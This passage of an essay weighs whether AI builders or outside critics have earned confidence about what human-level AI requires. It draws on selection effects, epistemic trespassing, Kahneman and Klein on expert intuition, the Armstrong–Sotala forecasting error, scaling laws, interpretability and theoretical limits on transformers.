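Even honest builders could give a misleading picture, because people choose where to work. Suppose that 1,000 engineers are evenly split on whether AI will match human reasoning within ten years. If 40% of the believers join AI companies but only 10% of the doubters do, the companies gain 200 believers and 50 doubters. A survey of these recruits would find that 80% expect AI to match human reasoning within ten years, even though none of them has learned anything yet from building it.

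In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of their own industry. This counts against a simple version of the argument from interests, in which builders say only what suits their employers. Employees who ask for restraint are usually speaking against their short-term financial interest, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

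The letter is a much weaker answer to the argument from selection. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to join an AI company and to worry about how fast the company is moving. These employees may therefore have signed because of a belief they already held when they applied. The number of signatures also cannot show what most builders think, because it leaves out everyone who saw the letter and did not sign.

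Outside critics have incentives of their own. A writer known for calling language models a dead end has an audience that expects to hear it again, and would lose face by changing position. The same is true of a speaker known for predicting that AI will transform everything within five years. Selection also affects critics. A person who concludes that the evidence on AI is unclear has little reason to write a column, so the outsiders who publish are probably more certain than the full group of outsiders who have thought about the question.

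*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives a reason to doubt that listeners can identify the side with the worse incentives and discount it. Someone may trust one expert over another because the other seems compromised by money, but a non-expert usually cannot tell whose interests bias them more. A salary at an AI company is easy to see, but a critic's hidden fear of embarrassment may be the stronger influence. Outsiders can fairly cite builders' interests as a reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but those interests do not show that the outsiders are right.

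### Replies to the charge of trespassing

Ballantyne asks people who cross into another field to lower their confidence, and several writers think he asks this of too many people. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who sets the boundaries between fields. The biologist Richard Dawkins is a common example of a trespasser because he writes about religion without training in the philosophy of religion. Smith asks why philosophers should be the authorities on religion when clergy may know as much about the divine and sociologists have better methods for studying its effects on society.

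AI raises a similar question. Psychologists and philosophers were studying reasoning long before anyone trained a language model, so whether a model can reason is not obviously a question for machine-learning researchers alone. But if a question doesn't belong to a single field, people may need evidence from several fields to answer it, which was Ballantyne's point about hybridized questions. Smith's reply therefore supports treating builders and outsiders alike more than it justifies the confidence of either.

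Another reply is that fields overlap much more than people who warn of trespassing suggest. A blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's advice to transplant bone marrow because she knows the patient cannot absorb enough food to cope with the procedure. This crosses a boundary between fields, but she would be a worse doctor if she didn't do it. Because lawyers help write the criteria for brain death into hospital policy, a hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about those criteria, but not about ventilator settings. On this view, people have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that their own competence covers it, and they need no special excuse for crossing the boundary.

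Outsiders seem able to judge some claims about AI without having built it. A statistician can say that a test has too few questions to support a company's claim, and a neuroscientist can say whether brain research supports Benjamin Riley's premise that language is separate from intelligence. But if either made a confident claim about what a further stage of training would do to a model, they would go beyond their expertise.

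Outsiders sometimes see what specialists have missed. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some significant scientific discoveries would have been impossible without people who ventured outside their own fields. InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists could not solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents.

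These successes are real, but people tend to remember the outsiders who were right. The InnoCentive figure is better evidence because it includes the problems nobody solved, though it does not count all the wrong answers submitted. Chemists could also test each proposed solution, so a bad one did little harm. There is no such test today for a claim that AI will never reason, and people may act on it for years before they find out whether it was true.

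In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that more trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence than most philosophers have recognised. Other philosophers had allowed that trespassing is appropriate for someone who has these, but Levy and Varley argue that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. Deferring, for them, means taking people's opinions and the shape of a field's debates very seriously, and being suitably cautious about dissent. They think knowing how to do this comes mostly from long experience in a field, and that trespassers almost always lack it.

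Collins describes an example of such know-how. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had been controversial since the early 1970s, published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might deserve a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that none of them had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that specialists ignored the paper, but a newcomer could not have known from the text to do the same.

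An outside critic of AI can easily make the same kind of mistake by building an argument on a paper that specialists stopped taking seriously long ago. Specialists can also be wrong about whom to ignore. The people who assured the inventors of the TEA laser that it could not work were wrong, for example. Levy and Varley's condition allows an outsider to disagree in such a case, but the outsider should first know what most specialists think and why.

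### What outsiders have to do

This position gives little support to people who form their views of AI by reading alone. *Forensic Anthropology as a Discipline* quotes Collins and Evans's warning that people who read the literature on a disputed subject, without contact with the researchers, can get "a false impression" of the content of the science and how certain it is. For example, a reader may see ten papers that report a limit on language models and not know that researchers regard eight of them as tests of outdated systems.

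Outsiders also have to stay in contact with the field, as Collins learned from his second game. He had been as close to it as any outsider could be, but by then he had been away for some years. On a question about why physicists might put a future detector underground, he was sure that his answer was right and the physicists' was wrong. He believed that the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors, and that a shallow tunnel would solve it. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that wind had little effect and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, which would require a much deeper tunnel.

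The claim that developers train language models to predict the next word may have aged in the same way. It fitted the models of GPT-2's time better than it fits today's chatbots. A critic who learned the subject then and has since lost touch with it could repeat the claim in good faith and, like Collins, feel sure that the specialists were wrong.

Close contact can weaken an outsider's independence. Collins says he came to like the physicists and their project. An AI critic who spends years among engineers may absorb their hopes along with their knowledge, and develop some of the bias that outsiders complain about in builders. Talking to researchers who disagree with each other, including some who have left the large companies or never worked for them, would probably reduce this risk.

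Collins thought a short conversation could have filled most of his technical gaps, but learning who in the field was reliable and who was biased would have taken years. He kept emails from the first two days of discussion of the 2015 detection. He knew only about 20 of the 45 people who wrote them, and he thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Many people who make confident claims about AI do not seem ever to have had this kind of contact with the field, so the argument from interactional expertise gives a listener no reason to trust their confidence.

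## The case that neither builders nor outsiders have earned confidence

Someone can accept that builders have special know-how and that some outsiders become fluent in the field, and still distrust both groups, because neither ability shows that a person can tell what a machine needs to reason as people do. On this view, people earn confidence by making many similar judgements and quickly learning which were wrong, and nobody has been able to do that for human-level AI.

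### When experience makes judgement reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared two lines of research that seemed to conflict. Klein had studied people whose quick judgements were good, such as fire commanders who usually thought of one plan, checked it in their heads and acted on it. Kahneman had studied errors, including his own. In the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate.

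The two expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

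Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but it does not help them much, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

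People usually cannot tell by introspection whether their intuition comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together, whatever its quality, so repeated weak evidence can make someone very sure. For example, a person may feel much better informed after reading ten columns than after reading one, even if all ten make the same argument that language models only predict the next word.

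The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that the task matters as much as the person. He suggested that researchers disagreed about experts partly because some had studied clinical psychologists and others had studied physicists. Kahneman and Klein report that he found evidence of real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts and people who select job applicants. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think that most professionals have it.

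*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) supports Shanteau, finding that the accuracy of weather forecasters' temperature and precipitation forecasts differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. If forecasting AI is similar, a listener may learn more by asking what someone is predicting than by asking who they are.

### Two judgements about AI

A training run converges if the model's error falls and then levels off. If the run goes wrong, the error may jump and never recover. An engineer who predicts that a run will converge can watch the error from the first hours and usually knows within days if the prediction was wrong. Someone who makes two such predictions a week gets about a hundred results a year. Few people have seen many of the largest runs, because they last for weeks and cost millions of dollars, but engineers can test the settings on small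 models first.

Nobody has had practice at judging what human-level AI requires, because no one has yet built a system that all sides accept as human-level. In the meantime, almost any result can seem to support a person's existing view. Someone who thinks AI needs a body, as Hubert Dreyfus did, can count every year without human-level AI as confirmation, even if bodies are unnecessary and the work is just slow. Someone who thinks more computing power is enough can count every improved model as confirmation, though models could keep improving for years and still fall short of human level.

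*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises the features of tasks on which experts do well, drawing on Shanteau and on Kahneman and Klein. It does not rate these two questions on those features, but most of the ratings seem clear.

| Experts do better when | Will this training run converge? | What does human-level AI require? |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | Yes, in hours or days | None that all sides accept |
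| The task repeats | Yes, with different data and settings | No |
| They can analyse the result objectively | Yes, by measuring the error | Only in part, since people define "human-level" differently |
| They can split the problem into parts | Yes, for example data, settings and hardware | Only in part, since nobody has an agreed list of parts |
| The problem is predictable | Fairly, at sizes that people have tried | Unknown |

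Experience building AI systems helps people answer questions about training, but it doesn't put them in a better position to answer questions about what a model can do. For example, an engineer can see that training has converged, but this only means that the error has settled, which doesn't show whether the model can reason.

### A parable about addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for writing about the risks of AI rather than for building it, described this problem in a 2007 parable, *Artificial Addition*. He imagines people who add by instinct, much as real people see, and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up answers in a table that experts have filled in by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. The best experts expect it to take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as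 a twelve-year-old.

Everyone has a theory about what machine addition is missing, but nobody tries to find out how addition works. One person wants to enter more facts, and another wants a machine that learns them by looking at apples, as children do. Others want the machine to read the Web, or propose copying evolution, scanning a brain or waiting for more computing power. Some insist that machine addition is impossible because the brain uses quantum physics, or because a calculator handles only labels, not actual numbers.

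Yudkowsky blames both "researchers and opinionated bystanders", but builders can learn more from the researchers' mistake. An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 entries, or 10,201. Extending it to 200 brings the total to 40,401, so doubling the range roughly quadruples the work. An engineer who had spent years filling in such tables would have good reason to call adding larger numbers very hard. But a child who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length using only the 100 sums of single digits, so the difficulty the engineer found comes from using tables rather than from addition itself.

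Yudkowsky does not set out his argument formally, but the case against both groups can use it like this:

1. To know what a machine needs in order to have an ability, a person must understand how that ability works.
2. Nobody understands how human-level reasoning works.
3. So nobody knows what a machine needs in order to have it.
4. People should not be confident about things they do not know, so neither builders nor outsiders should be confident about what human-level reasoning requires.

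The first premise is too strong. People can learn that a recipe works without knowing why, as the laser builder with four contradictory theories did. Developers have also trained AI systems to do things, such as find mathematical proofs, without first having to explain how people do them. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 the best systems had won gold but failed to solve the hardest problem.

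The premise is more plausible if it requires either an explanation or a working example of the ability. The argument then fails for abilities that machines already have, but it still applies to those they lack. It also doesn't rule out weaker claims, such as that one ingredient will probably help.

Yudkowsky goes further than this argument allows. One of his misguided characters proposes training neural networks to add without understanding how they do it, which is close to what AI developers went on to do with many other abilities. He thinks such attempts to get around ignorance fail: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." This is also a requirement claim, because it implies that AI needs a basic insight its builders lack. His readers know how addition works, so they can see that the people in the parable are confused. But neither he nor his readers knew how intelligence works,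 so they could not see in the same way that builders needed to understand it.

Yudkowsky does offer a real example. Researchers once tried dozens of modified logics to capture everyday reasoning, such as becoming less sure of a burglary after learning that an earthquake might have set off the alarm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probability networks provided a much simpler solution. This shows that a new insight can replace years of patching, but not that every hard problem needs one. A defender could say that modern AI also depended on insights, or that it still falls short of human reasoning. Either may be true, but the claim is very hard to test unless someone says in advance what would count as an insight.

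### Experts, non-experts and a spreadsheet error

People who doubt both groups often cite Armstrong and Sotala, who studied 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI that could match human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range. He and Sotala classed 62 of the dated predictions as coming from experts and 33 from non-experts.

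Armstrong and Sotala found that supposed experts and supposed non-experts made very similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Among the supposed experts, 34% placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction, compared with 39% of the supposed non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped people predict dates. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

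That conclusion rested on a mistake, which Katja Grace found while working with the same data at AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) points out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had several columns for how each person had reached a prediction, such as by a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, and the analysis seems to have treated these as the experts' predictions. Grace reports that Armstrong and Sotala both agreed there had been an error.

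The label seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave other reasons went into the other group, along with most non-experts. Because each group contained both experts and non-experts, comparing the groups could not show whether experts and non-experts predicted differently. A lesser problem was that five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Such repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

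Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. One group came from people who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
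| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were about twice as likely as AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, and the mixed group of others was much more pessimistic about progress. But these figures show only what people thought. Which group was right depends on whether human-level AI arrives in, say, 20 years or 80. Selection could also explain some of the AGI researchers' optimism.

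So the corrected data don't support the claim that experts are as bad as everyone else, and they don't show that experts are better either. The predictions still disagree widely, though, and Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years were common. If one person predicts 2020 and another predicts 2070, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

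Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning, used similar reasoning to detect overconfidence before anyone knew the answers. He had noticed that people with firm opinions about AI tend to express them vaguely. They say, for instance, that AI can never reason, but not that it will never win at a particular game, because someone could prove the second claim wrong. In November 2024 he invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to answer about 30 specific questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the rest asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

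For one question, respondents gave a range for the percentage of other participants that AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at least half of these ranges will be wrong whatever the result. With good calibration, about 10% would be wrong. Respondents could have avoided this by giving wider ranges, and anyone who had no idea could have answered 0 to 100%.

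One question is normally weak evidence about calibration, because a single surprise can catch a whole group of careful forecasters at once. Here, no result could make most of the group right, so they were too confident on average even before the contest. Some individuals may still have chosen sensible ranges, and the wording may have exaggerated the disagreement, since people could have had different contests in mind. But Carlini says he saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, and he sees it both in people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and in people who dismiss language models as a fad. His respondents were volunteers who read his website, so the exercise cannot show how common the problem is among builders or the public.

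The questions concern 2027 and 2030, so in October 2026 it is too early to score most of the answers. Some ranges already look too low. In February 2025 Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 model probably scored above 90% on the programming question. Since he asked about the best AI system, later models could only raise that figure, and anyone who set an upper limit below 90% was probably wrong within three months. Carlini also mentions a question about how many theorems AI will prove. By mid-2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and software had checked them. Whether these count will depend on the exact terms of his question.

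### Where people can earn confidence

The case against both groups is much weaker for questions that are answered soon. Engineers can learn from their training runs, and anyone can write down a prediction about next year's models and check it. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results and found that forecasters had overestimated progress on one programming test. Someone who often checks their predictions can learn to give better ones, or wider ranges, without having trained a model.

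Long-range claims are harder to test, but people can sometimes break them into smaller ones. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this, along with building models that can be tested against existing data. A critic who says that more training with current methods will never produce human-level reasoning could name a task that models trained this way should still fail in two years, and an optimist could name one they should pass. The results would show whether each person's theory was useful for prediction, though they wouldn't settle the larger question.

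Some kinds of progress are easier to predict than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes a lot of hard work, which they call "grind", from progress that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. People who forecast that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed are treating it as grind. Their forecasts are only as good as the argument that no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never made that argument.

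Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust judgements that experts cannot fully explain, but people can also justify confidence with evidence that does not depend on their intuition. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that one kind of training failed on a simple map task, and readers could examine the experiment without trusting the researchers' instincts. A sound argument that AI needs some ingredient would deserve confidence for the same reason, even if its author had no record of predictions and had never built an AI system.

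Success on easy questions can make people feel sure about hard ones. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, and who become overconfident about the latter. An engineer who has correctly predicted hundreds of training runs may feel just as sure about when AI will match human reasoning, as may a critic who keeps finding mistakes in chatbots and concludes that it never will. Both have real evidence of skill, but at a different task, and Kahneman and Klein warn that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where that skill ends.

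## When it is justified to say that AI methods are well understood

The middle step of the running example, "That method is well understood", can mean different things. A baker who has used one recipe for years can repeat it exactly and tell how much longer a larger loaf needs in the oven, but may not know why dough rises. A chemist who can explain why it rises may not know how large a loaf can get before it collapses.

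The same kinds of knowledge apply to AI. People may know the procedure well enough to write it down and repeat it. They may have measured regularities in its results. They may know the mechanism, which is what happens inside a trained model when it produces an answer. Or they may know the limits of what the procedure can produce. Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

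| What "well understood" may refer to | What would support it | Whether an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Written steps that other teams follow with similar results | Yes, where developers publish code and data |
| Regularities | Measurements that fit a formula, and correct predictions about models nobody had yet trained | Often, by reanalysing published results or training small models |
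| Mechanism | An account of the internal steps behind an answer, tested by changing those steps | On models with public weights; otherwise only through what developers publish |
| Limits | A proof whose assumptions fit the real system, or failures that persist as systems grow | Yes for the proof, though judging whether its assumptions fit takes knowledge of the system |

### The procedure

Pretraining lowers the average of −log *p* for the correct next tokens, which researchers call the loss, by repeating a short loop. A program computes the loss on a passage of text and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly higher. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop starts again with new text. In symbols:

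new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002.

A developer can record every one of these numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says few fast-moving sciences are this open: "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Outsiders can follow the whole procedure for Olmo 3, but not for the largest commercial models. With that exception, it is fair to call the procedure well understood.

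People can know how to carry out a procedure without knowing why it works, and builders have argued about how much that matters. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google told a major machine-learning conference that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, but he did not claim that theory had caught up with practice. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well, partly because they lacked theoretical guarantees.

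The builders on both sides of this public dispute agreed that the methods worked and that nobody could fully explain why. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, explains that the speakers used the word "alchemy" for a method that gets practical results, "not as a pejorative". They wanted better experiments more than theorems. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching, because newcomers see magic when experts don't explain their methods in small pieces. If LeCun's history is right, the lack of a theory is not evidence that a technology is near its limit.

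### Regularities in the loss

The best-known regularities in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

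*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the text term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.97. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and reduces the two terms to 0.037 and 0.032, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.89.

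A loss of 1.97 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (the geometric mean, e^−1.97). A hundred times the computing power raises that to about 15%, and an ideal predictor would reach about 16%.

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used their scaling laws to predict that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, would perform better with the same computing power. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

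Until then, builders had been getting this wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Companies had built GPT-3, Gopher, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG with between 175 and 530 billion weights, but had trained each on only 270 to 300 billion tokens. The people with the most experience of large models had a formula that seemed to work, but it led them to use their computing power inefficiently.

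The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues shows that an outsider with statistical skill can find a mistake in AI research without training any language models. They did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 results by reading the position and colour of dots in a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of model size and training text in three ways, and the third gave one quantity as between 0.454 and 0.455. A range that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected one implied about 20, which matched the other two methods and Chinchilla itself.

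Outsiders who train models can still draw wrong conclusions because they lack know-how. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for scaling laws in very small models, some with only 4 million weights, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. When they tried 4 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one. A critic who tried only 4 could report in good faith that scaling laws do not exist. This supports the builders' argument that practical experience matters, although anyone can now read the method in the paper.

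The laws are also measurements, and researchers have no agreed explanation for why loss falls in this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents α and β from the data and the model's design. The paper compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which people used before anyone could explain them.

### Why predicted loss does not fix abilities

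Loss is an average over many tokens, and an ability can depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 in the test text is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from under 1% to about 90%. But the average loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a chart.

Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. At 95% per token, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Changing the scoring method removes some but not all of these jumps.

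For example, the corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Someone who had only the formula could have predicted the small difference in loss but not the gap in exam scores.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, performance followed a clean trend in one set of models and went up and down in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho used models from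 two existing projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make abilities easier to predict.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a system that forecasts a model's accuracy on a task using its loss on individual tokens instead of the overall average. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, an error 44% smaller than that of a standard formula. However, the system also needs the model's earlier scores on each task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

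Loss still helps predict a model's abilities. Researchers have found that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Testing one model therefore tells researchers a lot about what another such model with the same loss can do. They know much less about what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached.

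### The mechanism inside a trained model

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little developers know about their own models. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the design, the data and the training method, but not the internal steps by which the model produces an answer.

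Interpretability is the study of those steps. Researchers first looked at single neurons, the small units that make up a network, and found that most responded to several unrelated concepts. They then used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so 30 million might be 3% of the total or less.

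Researchers can also trace how features affect each other. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". These chains are called circuits. By early 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of them by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Changing a feature is a stronger test of what it does than observing it. When Anthropic strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

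So researchers understand some mechanisms in some models and have tested them by experiment, but they can't yet explain most of what a large model does. Amodei's figures are from spring 2025, and the field has had a year and a half to improve on them, but specialists were still making similar judgements in 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by 14 researchers who are optimistic about a future theory, says that present understanding "remains primitive".

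Amodei's admission serves some of his interests, so the fact that it makes his company look bad doesn't prove it is honest. He uses it to argue for export controls on chips and for more research of the kind Anthropic does, and he writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. His statement is more convincing because academic theorists, who do not share those interests, agree with it. Outsiders can also try the methods on models with public weights, and Amodei notes that much of the research does not need huge computing resources.

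### A limit that theory did establish

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that this design limits what a transformer can compute in one pass.

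They compared the transformer with a circuit made of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In outline, the proof has four steps:

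1. Assume that the model stores each number with limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
2. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can then do everything that one layer does, including averaging over all the tokens.
3. The model has a fixed number of layers, so joining these circuits together gives another circuit of fixed depth.
4. Anything the model can work out in one pass is therefore in TC⁰.

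*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses.

One problem that is probably outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version of this problem. A fast method is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds, so it should fail on a long enough list.

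The word "should" is necessary because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ includes every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The limit also applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a model with enough layers might handle a list of 1,000 instructions correctly.

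The theorem also assumes that the model answers immediately after reading its input, and this assumption matters more for chatbots. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that letting the model use its own earlier output would break their formal setup, and chatbots do use their earlier output. A model can write down the order of the cups after the first instruction, read that back, apply the second instruction and continue. It then does only one easy step in each pass, using the text as its memory.

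A year later the same two researchers worked out how much these intermediate steps help (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*). The table gives their results, some of which assume a slightly modified transformer and standard conjectures about computation.

| Intermediate steps for an input of *n* tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
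| In proportion to log *n* (about 10 if *n* is 1,000) | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* (about 1,000) | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups problem |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* (1,000,000 for *n*²) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A critic in 2022 could have quoted the first theorem accurately and still been wrong to apply it to a chatbot that writes out its work, because the theorem limits what a model can do in one pass and the chatbot makes many. Limits on a component often don't apply to the whole system, because people can connect the component to memory, tools or more copies of itself.

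The later theorem shows only that some setting of the weights would solve these problems. Training might never find that setting, so the theorem does not show that chatbots can reason well. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's map task, for example, changing the training sometimes fixed the failure, so the design was capable of the task. Long chains of steps can also take too much computation to run. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these theorems with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

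### The missing premise

The running example lacks a premise, which would have to be something like *no model trained to predict text can reason at a human level, however large it is and however people use it*. This premise nearly restates the conclusion, so anyone who asserts it needs separate evidence for it.

A theorem about one pass through a model does not establish a limit on the model's abilities, since it does not cover reasoning that the model writes out. The scaling formula does not establish one either, because *E* is a limit on prediction. A hundred times more computing power lowers the loss by only 0.09, but this does not show that abilities are near their ceiling. A model that reached *E* would predict text as well as possible, including text in which people reason, and the two sides disagree about whether it would have to reason to do so.

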